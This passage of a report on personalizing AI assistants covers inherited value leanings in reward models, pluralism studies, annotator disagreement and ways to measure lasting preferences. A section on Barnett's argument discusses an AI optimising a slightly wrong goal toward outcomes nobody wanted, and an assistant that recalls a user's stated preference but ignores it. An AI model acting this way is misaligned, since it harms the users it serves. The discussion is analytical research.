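They also worked out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Suppose a developer trains a model towards a reward r, with the usual penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the probability of answer y to question x becomes

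P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)] + a constant for each question

The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so any two models define a reward that would turn one into the other. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, each answer's reward depends on how much more likely Llama is to give it than Gemma is. Christian and colleagues weighted this log ratio by the answer's average probability in the two models, so that strings neither model would produce didn't dominate the ranking. In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" came first among some 85,500 candidates and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama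 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then tested whether further preference training would remove the difference by training their own reward models from the small Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. In other runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data left a smaller gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially. Alibaba's Qwen models leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and their gap from the other two did not close after about 100,000 comparisons. A Gemma and Llama pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, but the training method deliberately preserves part of the base model's behaviour, so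 it may have preserved the lean as well.

One likely explanation is that the comparisons contain little information on the matter. An annotator who picks the clearer of two explanations of a tax form reveals nothing about love and freedom, so training on such choices probably does little to change the base model's assumptions about them. The same would apply to any preference that rarely comes up in the comparisons, including many that make a person atypical.

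The experiment used only one-word answers, and the word a model scores highest may be a poor guide to how it plans a journey. Christian and colleagues traced the lean to the pretrained models but not to particular texts, and the reward models they trained themselves were all small. When two reward models trained on the same annotators' judgments disagree, at least one is wrong about those annotators, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer because it didn't ask people the same questions.

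The population prior depends on the base model. Each user's deviation is measured from a shared direction, and a new base model can move that direction. If a company replaces its assistant's base model, the deviations it estimated for each user may no longer fit, and it should measure the personalization gain again.

Later training can still change a model's values despite the inherited lean. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) uses tens of thousands of questions that set one value against another to track Olmo-3, a model whose developers published every training stage. The values it expressed changed considerably when the developers trained it on example answers, and again when they trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They changed little in the final stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. The model favored safety-related values more after training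 on the example answers, then less after training on the preference pairs, although the developers had curated those pairs. These changes are compatible with the inherited lean, because training can move two models far in the same direction and still leave a gap between them. A developer should therefore test the population prior on the finished assistant, since neither the base model nor the training data reliably predicts it.

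### What a model's grasp of human values proves

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that models like GPT-4 count against an older worry about AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long stressed that human values are complicated, and that anyone who tries to write them down as a goal for a machine will leave out something important. Barnett replied that GPT-4 already came fairly close to a usable description of human values. If a machine's goal can simply refer to such a model's judgments, nobody has to write the values down.

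Critics replied that MIRI had never doubted that a capable AI would understand human values, only that anyone could make it care about them. Barnett accepts this, and his post opens by asking readers not to attribute the opposite view to MIRI. But he claims that developers need some description of human values before they can make an AI care about them, and he thinks MIRI's researchers once saw producing one as an important unsolved problem.

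Critics also doubted that a nearly correct description is good enough. Someone with a false belief about the world will eventually run into evidence against it, but no such evidence corrects a slightly wrong goal, and a powerful system that pursues that goal may bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

On ordinary cases, the evidence since 2023 supports Barnett. Models predict average judgments of manners and morals well, and nobody had to write those judgments out as rules. But the reward models give some support to the critics' second point. Training a language model to maximise reward is a search for the highest-scoring answers, and when Christian and colleagues looked for those answers, the two families ranked different words highest. Two descriptions of human values can agree on most everyday cases and still produce different results when a system optimises hard for them.

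Both sides were discussing values that people broadly share, but an assistant for one person also needs to know that person's own preferences. The retired teacher still benefits if Barnett is right, since her assistant can check whether most people would object to an action before taking it, without a rule for every case. The critics' distinction between knowing and caring also applies to the assistant's model of her. An assistant may have a note that she wants no apologies in her letters, repeat it correctly when she asks, and still apologise in the next draft. A developer therefore has to test the drafts as well as the assistant's recall of the note.

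## Checking whose preferences the model treats as typical

A model can predict the average judgment closely and still suit some people much better than others. Several of the averages in the previous section came only from Americans. A developer with users in India, or with many religious users anywhere, can't assume that the same population prior fits those users.

### From opinion polls to everyday requests

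Researchers first used opinion polls to check whose preferences models treat as typical. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) put questions from American public opinion surveys to language models and compared their answers with the public's. Using existing polls saved work because pollsters had already collected the public's answers, but the results depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the World Values Survey, which compares values across countries. Letting a model reason before it answered, or sampling its answers instead of taking the most probable one, changed how closely it seemed to resemble people, and the measured resemblance could be too high or too low. *GYROval* (2026) lists contradictory findings on multiple-choice formats. In one study, the models' choices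 became closer to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, while in another, cultural alignment effects grew stronger without fixed options.

Newer tests look at the answers models write for users. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of people's viewpoints that a model's answer represents. With 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models, average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint was represented. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues took text people had written in their own words, split it into separate claims and checked how well a model's answer covered them.

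A model could score well on coverage by listing every conceivable opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures validity, the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people support. If people hold five views and an answer presents four, only two of which people hold, its coverage is 0.4 and its validity is 0.5.

Coverage is a good measure for questions that a user wants to think over. It is less useful for the retired teacher, whose assistant can describe flights and night trains equally well but has to book one of them. For choices like this, a developer needs to know which option the model favors when it has no information about the user's preferences.

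### What people chose and what the models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Meta, measured this lean on ordinary requests. The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a request for a wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date. Each participant saw 20 of these requests and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. One answer was what Llama 3.3 70B wrote by default. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

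For 70% of the requests, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (including personal autonomy and tolerance). Participants scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival-oriented one, and the researchers averaged each person's scores. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to score each answer against the balanced one. GPT-4o's scores matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time on the answers they had labelled.

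In every country, people's scores centred on "balanced" and spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The rest preferred answers that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the 21 models typically wrote.

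The 41% excludes every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the curated answers, so participants often had two answers of one kind and one of the other. That is a fair reason, but people in all five countries picked the default more often than the 25% expected from random choice. The population prior was a decent guess for Americans, though they still rejected it about two times in five, and a much weaker one for Indians.

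The exclusion also makes the individual scores noisy. A participant saw about 14 requests on the two scales, and a typical American had five or six choices left after the defaults were excluded, or fewer than three per scale. If everyone had picked at random among the curated answers, three times on each scale, about 40% would have scored in the quarter that contained nearly all the models' scores. People surely weren't picking at random, but we can't tell from the figure how many of them hold lasting preferences that the models miss. The evidence for the models' lean is stronger, since each model answered every request 20 times. The models date from early 2025 or before, so a developer should repeat the measurement on a current one.

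Inglehart and Welzel's scales separate countries well in the original survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride. On everyday requests, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between countries and a great deal within each, so an assistant learns little about a user's taste in wedding toasts from knowing that she lives in Brazil. The user's language does affect what the models write. Their value leanings were weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When the researchers asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, it praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English but mentioned free access and saving time in Hindi. The prior therefore needs to be tested separately in each language users write in.

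### Preferences that ordinary sampling hides

Zhang and colleagues think the models have learned about other values. The models can write a traditional answer, but they rarely do so by default. *POW* (2025) similarly distinguishes the political position a model takes unprompted from the range of positions it will argue for on request. Asking for an unusual answer usually helps, but most of the models in that study would not or could not argue for authoritarian views.

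The default matters most when developers collect human comparisons. They usually generate the candidate answers independently by temperature sampling. In this method, the model picks each next word at random according to its probabilities. The resulting answers differ much more in wording than in the values they express. Averaged across models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If every request were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, the 15% figure would mean that about one answer in 25 was traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of getting one.

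Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers. They asked the model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one secular answer in the set makes a second less likely.

Annotators can express preferences only among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss, and all four candidate replies are secular. A religious annotator who would have wanted some mention of faith picks the warmest reply, so her choice is recorded as a preference for warmth. Collecting more comparisons among secular replies would not reveal her preference for mentioning faith.

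To test this, Zhang and colleagues took requests from PRISM, a set of conversations about values, and had GPT-4o act as an annotator who always favours one value. They then trained models on its choices. When the candidate answers were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the favoured value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. When the answers came from a single model that had been asked for variety, the trained models expressed the value more strongly roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Real annotators are less consistent than GPT-4o was here, so the gains would probably be smaller with people. The team then used the new method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. A later section describes how this dataset, Community Alignment, is used to test personal reward models.

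### How alike different models' answers are

Sampling from 21 models helped so little because different models often write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. On a scale where 1 means identical, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

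Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers mean little without a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. Nobody has measured how much people repeat one another on the same requests. In the critics' own sample, 80.5% of the metaphors for time used a river, but dozens of rarer images also appeared, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* also attributes much of the apparent narrowing after preference training to models dropping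 poor answers and combining several views in one longer answer.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures and found that they tend to express similar content in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, models from five families became more repetitive individually, but they did not become more alike overall. The distance between models clearly changed on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. The models differed most in how they open and close an answer, in vocabulary, and in formatting. Switching models may therefore help a user with unusual tastes in presentation, but a user who wants unusual content is more likely to get the same suggestion in another tone.

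### What a single reward does with many users

Even with varied answers, a developer who trains one reward model has to merge the judgments of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, most obviously the annotator's identity. In their example, the developer of a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read something else.

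The best shared choice can be the one that most people like less, as with the caterer's nuts. Suppose 80% of users are well off and the other material is worth 1 to each of them, while the grant page is worth 20 to each of the remaining 20%, who are poor students. Averaged over all users, the grant page is worth 4 and the other material 0.8. But the comparisons record only that 80% chose the other material, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points higher. That gap would be the same if the grant page were worth 2,000 to each poor student.

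Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and the data are unlimited, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry rule ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting:

Borda count of an answer = the average, over the answers on offer, of the probability that a random annotator prefers it

The ranking therefore depends on which answers are offered. Suppose 55 of 100 users think the best reply to someone in mourning is practical advice alone, and rank advice with a short prayer second and a prayer alone last. The other 45 rank advice with a prayer first, a prayer alone second and advice alone last.

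| Reply | Preferred to advice | Preferred to advice with prayer | Preferred to prayer alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Advice with prayer | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Prayer alone | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.23 |

If the developer offers only the first two replies, advice alone gets the higher reward. If the developer adds a third reply, a prayer alone, advice with a prayer moves to the top, even though the third reply is nobody's favourite. A sampling method that never produces the third reply therefore affects how the reward model ranks the other two.

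No training method can fully fix this from comparisons alone because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, comparisons with hidden context don't in general contain enough information to recover the average benefit of each answer. A developer who wants to know how much the grant page matters has to ask people something other than which answer they prefer. The paper also acknowledges that giving intense preferences their full weight is risky, since a few people with extreme wishes could then outweigh everyone else.

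A developer can detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Their dataset mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about avoiding harm, without labeling which was which. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harm alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. An assistant could treat a wide range as a reason to ask its principal. But the range also widens when one person answers inconsistently, and the next section deals with separating the two causes.

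*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that naming the group to consider in the prompt was not enough to correct this. Even if a developer gets a language model to write a traditional reply, the reward model may score it low, and training would then make such replies rarer.

### Almost everyone is unusual about something

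Treating majority preferences as typical can serve most users badly on at least one matter. Suppose people have independent preferences on ten matters, and 80% share the majority preference on each. Only about 11% of people (0.8^10) would be in the majority on all ten, and the average person would be in the minority on two.

| Matters on which a person is in the minority | Share of people |
|---|---|
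| None | 11% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 30% |
| Three | 20% |
| Four or more | 12% |

The same thing happens with preferences held by fewer than one person in five. If one person in twenty departs from the majority on each matter, as with night trains in the earlier example, 40% of people are atypical on at least one of ten matters. An assistant that books travel, writes letters and manages money soon deals with fifty such matters, and 92% of people are atypical on at least one of those.

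Real preferences are correlated. If 80% of people side with the majority on nine matters in ten, and the other 20% on only four, each majority is still 80% and the average person is still in the minority on two matters in ten. But now 28% of people are typical on everything, while members of the smaller group are in the minority on an average of six matters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes such a user, whose tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's, so the model is wrong for her on all three.

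Bodies show the same pattern, even though body measurements are correlated. *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* reports that in 1952 Gilbert Daniels examined the measurements of 4,063 members of the United States Air Force and found that none was average on all ten dimensions he considered.

### Reporting results person by person

A mean score can hide all of this. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) built two test populations in which some users had uncommon preferences. In the first, a shared reward model correctly predicted 83.2% of all choices but only 56.7% of those made by the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In the second, its accuracy was 71.7% overall and 31.5% for users with rare preferences. The 31.5% is worse than guessing because the model kept predicting the majority's choice for people who wanted the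 opposite.

Adding personal information didn't reliably close the gap. In the first population, one personalized method scored 80.6% overall, less than three points below the shared model, but its accuracy for the minority fell to 34.0%. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have thought the two systems were similar. Zhao and colleagues' method raised the minority's accuracy to 75.0% and the majority's from 87.9% to 91.1%, so accuracy can improve for unusual users without falling for others. However, training it required knowing each user's group.

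An audit should therefore score the model for each person against that person's own choices, and report the average for the worst-served tenth of people alongside the overall mean. Ranking individuals also identifies poorly served people whom a breakdown by age, sex or country would miss, since a rare preference need not follow any of these. Zhao and colleagues also plot the model's accuracy for each user against how common that user's preferences are. A steep upward line means the model serves people better the more common their preferences are.

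The worst-served tenth of users will look bad partly by chance. If a model is right 80% of the time for every user and each user supplies ten test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth will still average about 56%. To correct for this, the developer should split each person's choices in two, use one half to find the worst-served tenth, and report that group's score on the other half. If the low scores were only bad luck, the second score will be about 80%. The developer should do this separately for travel, letters and money, because the people the model serves worst on one task may get average results on another.

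## Separating personal preference from noise in annotator disagreement

Chance also affects the data that reward models learn from. Two annotators may pick different responses to the same request because they want different things, because one of them read carelessly, or because neither cares which response wins. A personal model helps only if the difference lasts, because otherwise it learns a preference that the person won't show the next time. Before fitting a personal model, a developer needs to know how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from lasting differences between people.

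### How often annotators disagree, and over what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), based on work from 2024, examined individual annotators' judgments from two datasets that developers use to train reward models. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, but its original release left out those with high disagreement, which made annotators appear to agree more than they did.

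The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted what seemed to cause each disagreement. The main causes are listed below, and a pair can have several.

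| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are preferences about presentation, but some of the disagreement comes from unclear requests. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and annotators had to guess whether the user wanted a description of the database program or an imitation of it. The user knew which, and an assistant can ask, so some of this disagreement exists only because strangers did the judging.

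Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. In their tests, reward models that gave each response a single score were slightly worse than chance at telling strongly divided pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed. Language models used as judges did no better. On MultiPref, one judge declared a winner for 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of those on which annotators agreed.

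The evidence that the disagreement is personal is weaker. The researchers found sensible reasons for both choices, but an annotator who sees the merits of both a short answer and a long one might pick either on a given day. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) suggests that disagreement in HelpSteer2 is partly predictable, so it isn't all carelessness. But a model could predict it by recognizing close calls, without knowing anything about the annotators.

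A later analysis of MultiPref, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), has the same difficulty. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Chance could produce that rate, so it need not reflect a settled difference between experts and other people. If all four annotators were alike and each picked the better response 80% of the time, about 11% of such pairs would still have opposite winners.

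### Three explanations for the same split

A dataset usually records one answer per person for each pair of responses, and the person must choose one of the two. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that only the overall vote, not its cause, can be determined from such data. For example, at least three very different populations could produce a 50–50 vote between two responses.

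| Population | Vote | Same person changes her answer when asked again | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn and picks each response half the time | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A and half always want B | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

A personal model would help only in the second population. A developer can't determine from more votes whether that is the one she has, so she has to collect different information. Asking the same people the same question again identifies the groups with settled preferences, and letting people decline to choose identifies those with no preference.

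### Measuring persistent disagreement by asking twice

Persistent disagreement is the disagreement between people that remains after accounting for their inconsistency with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show how to calculate it from how often different people disagree about a pair and how often one person answers differently when asked again.

As before, let z be the probability that a person picks A, and let E stand for the average over people. If the same person answers twice, the answers differ when she says A and then B, or B and then A. This has probability 2z(1 − z), so the average over people is

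D_same = 2·E z − 2·E z²

If two randomly chosen people answer once each, each picks A with probability E z, which gives

D_diff = 2·E z − 2·(E z)²

The first terms cancel when D_same is subtracted:

D_diff − D_same = 2·(E z² − (E z)²) = 2 × the variance of z across people

Saravanan and colleagues score A as +1 and B as −1, so a person's average answer is 2z − 1. They define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of this average across people, which is four times the variance of z. Therefore

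D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

Suppose two different people disagree 35% of the time, and one person asked twice disagrees with herself 20% of the time. The gap is 0.15, so lasting differences between people account for 0.15 of the 0.35, or 43% of the disagreement. Persistent disagreement is twice the gap, or 0.30. It ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only when people split evenly into two groups and never change their answers.

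The same two rates give the variances for the shrinkage formula. On the +1/−1 scale, the variance between people is τ, or 0.30, and the noise variance is twice D_same, or 0.40. One answer from a person should therefore get a weight of 0.43 against the population average, and four separate answers to the same question should together get 0.75.

The method separates the four invented populations from the earlier section, all of which vote 70–30.

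| Users | D_diff | D_same | Persistent disagreement | Personalization gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 always want A and 30 always want B | 0.42 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Everyone wants A 70% of the time | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 of 100 want A nine times in ten and 25 want it one time in ten | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Half want A 60% of the time and half want it 80% of the time | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |

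The last row has some persistent disagreement but no gain. A developer can use τ to decide where a personal model might be worth building, but has to measure the gain separately.

The calculation assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, D_same comes out too low and τ too high. Waiting a long time before asking again and reversing the order of the responses reduce this risk. But if the wait is too long, she may change her mind, and the method will count that as noise, making τ too low. Someone who likes long answers at the weekend and short ones at work will also look inconsistent unless the developer records the occasion. Both rates must come from the same pairs, because people are less consistent when the choice is close.

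Lasting differences between annotators may also come from how they interpret the question rather than what they prefer. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "comforting". Both will repeat their answers, and τ will be high, although clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. A developer can find such cases by asking a few annotators how they understood the question.

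Repeats are fairly cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method built on annotators' comparisons. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Even 200 independent repeats are precise enough for a rough decision. If they show a D_same of 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.30 for τ could be off by about 0.11 even if D_diff is known exactly.

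### What a "no preference" option adds

Asking annotators the same question again can't distinguish someone who is torn from someone who doesn't care, because both change their answers. Forced choices also make minorities look larger than they are. In an earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators preferred a gentle letter and 30 a blunt one. The same vote would result if 40 wanted the gentle letter and the other 60 had no preference but split evenly because they had to choose. In that case, letting annotators decline to choose would show that none of them wanted the blunt letter.

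*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) shows how much a tie option can affect measured agreement. Two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they named opposite winners in just 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one person had a preference and the other called it a tie. The sample was small, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

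Some developers forbid ties. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked experts to compare pairs of long research reports and made them pick one from each pair. In pilot studies, ties had clustered on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. The researchers instead collected at least three judgments per pair, took the majority verdict, and discarded pairs that had no majority after a fourth. This is reasonable for training a general measure of report quality but a poor way to study individuals, because it removes the evidence of which experts cared about the difference.

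An annotator may still choose a single "no preference" button because they find two responses equally good, dislike both, or need to know more about the person who asked. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these reasons without more detailed options. The difference matters for an assistant because asking the user a question would help only in the last case.

### How consistent annotators are with themselves

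Few datasets show the same response to the same person twice. In one exception, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judging answers based on their own memories made the same choice 68% of the time when asked again three days later.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and on 36.7% in PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a request is.

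Both figures probably overstate the problem. Of 135 PRISM cases in which someone gave clearly different scores after an identical request, only 65 also involved an identical response. In the others, the annotator may have liked one response better. Four of the seven pairs of requests in PluriHarms differ in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of a child at risk. The other three pairs are a cleaner test because they ask for the same thing in different words. On these, 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

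The PRISM data also contain 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference, and that in 14 the annotator had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one person scored it 87 and then 54. These categories rest on the researchers' reading of what someone could plausibly care about. The cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the sample left out everyone who was consistent.

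In PluriHarms, annotators' inconsistency varied much more between topics than between people, and age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of it. This is one reason not to drop the inconsistent annotators. Another is that the more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A developer who removed them to clean the data would also be choosing a stricter standard of harm.

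There is good evidence that some differences between annotators persist. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. After reducing the influence of the sentences, a program could identify who had written a single answer 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it averaged 50 answers by the same person, its accuracy rose to 96%. However, the program could use people's wording as well as their judgment, and the study covered only four people, whose task was very different from a user's choice between letters.

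### Which subjects people agree on

How much annotators agree depends on what they are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the person but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the person's view, though the second figure is very uncertain. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, barely more than chance.

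Low agreement alone doesn't make persuasiveness a promising subject for a personal model. If people disagree 44% of the time, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88, depending on how often each person would make the same choice again.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) suggest considering the type of task before collecting data. If annotators disagree about how many times a name appears in a document, someone has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they may be drawing on different beliefs and experiences, and the developer should keep their separate answers. Forcing agreement on such questions can make the data worse. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of violence on television whose detailed rules led coders to agree closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime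 show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The type of question gives only a first guess at whether disagreement reflects personal preference or noise, because people can be careless about moral questions and have settled tastes in formatting. Having the same annotators repeat a sample of each kind of task can replace that guess with a measurement.

### When to average out, personalize or ask

Saravanan and colleagues combine the two measurements into a decision rule. In their simulations, both cut-offs were 0.15.

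| What the developer finds | What to do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15% of people have no preference | Ask for more information, or don't choose | "Book somewhere nice for lunch" |
| Few lack a preference, and persistent disagreement is above 0.15 | Personalize | How blunt a letter should be |
| Few lack a preference, and persistent disagreement is 0.15 or lower | Average out the differences | Which of two explanations of a tax form is clearer |

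The first row needs a qualification. If most people have no preference because the options are equally good, the assistant should pick one without asking. If they have no preference because they would need to know more to choose, it should ask. Developers who make this change should also check how they score the assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses covering several readings of an unclear request, but 6.94 to responses that asked what the user meant. Training the assistant to maximize such scores would discourage it from asking.

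Applying the rule to one question at a time takes a lot of data. Suppose persistent disagreement is 0.30 and the developer wants a guaranteed 95% chance of choosing the right row. The formulas in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* require about 27,000 single answers, 6,800 repeated pairs and 430 answers with a "no preference" option. These are worst-case figures. The researchers used far fewer answers when they tested the rule, but only on simulated data. In practice a developer would have to pool similar questions, such as all those about the tone of a letter.

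The rule can also give the wrong result for an atypical principal. In the earlier example, one traveller in twenty takes night trains nine times in ten, and the others take them one time in ten. Different people disagree 24% of the time and the same person disagrees with herself 18% of the time, so persistent disagreement is only 0.12. Following the rule means averaging out the differences, so the retired teacher gets the flight again. A small τ can mean that people hardly differ or that a few people differ a great deal from the rest. The cut-off should therefore be lower where a mistake would seriously affect those few people.

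A developer can look for such people by repeating the question only to those who gave the unusual answer. In this example, about 140 of 1,000 travellers would choose the night train the first time. If everyone had the same underlying preference, only about 20 of the 140 would choose it again. Here about 50 would, and roughly 40 of those, like the teacher, usually want the train.

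## What recommender systems show about popular and personal choices

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or articles to show each user. Unlike most annotator datasets, they record hundreds of choices by the same person. Their developers have also spent two decades measuring how much using a person's own history improves on a list of what most people like, which is the same quantity as the personalization gain.

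### From a random list to a viewing history

Developers usually test a recommender against simpler methods that use less information.

| Method | What it shows a user |
|---|---|
| Random | Titles picked by chance |
| Most popular | The same list of widely watched titles for everyone |
| Matrix factorization | Titles that fit the tastes inferred from her past ratings or choices |
| Sequence model | Titles that fit her present tastes, inferred from what she has watched and in what order |

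A recommender's population prior is its list of popular titles, so the gain from personalization is the improvement over that list. Comparing personalized recommendations with random titles would also count the benefit of knowing what people in general enjoy.

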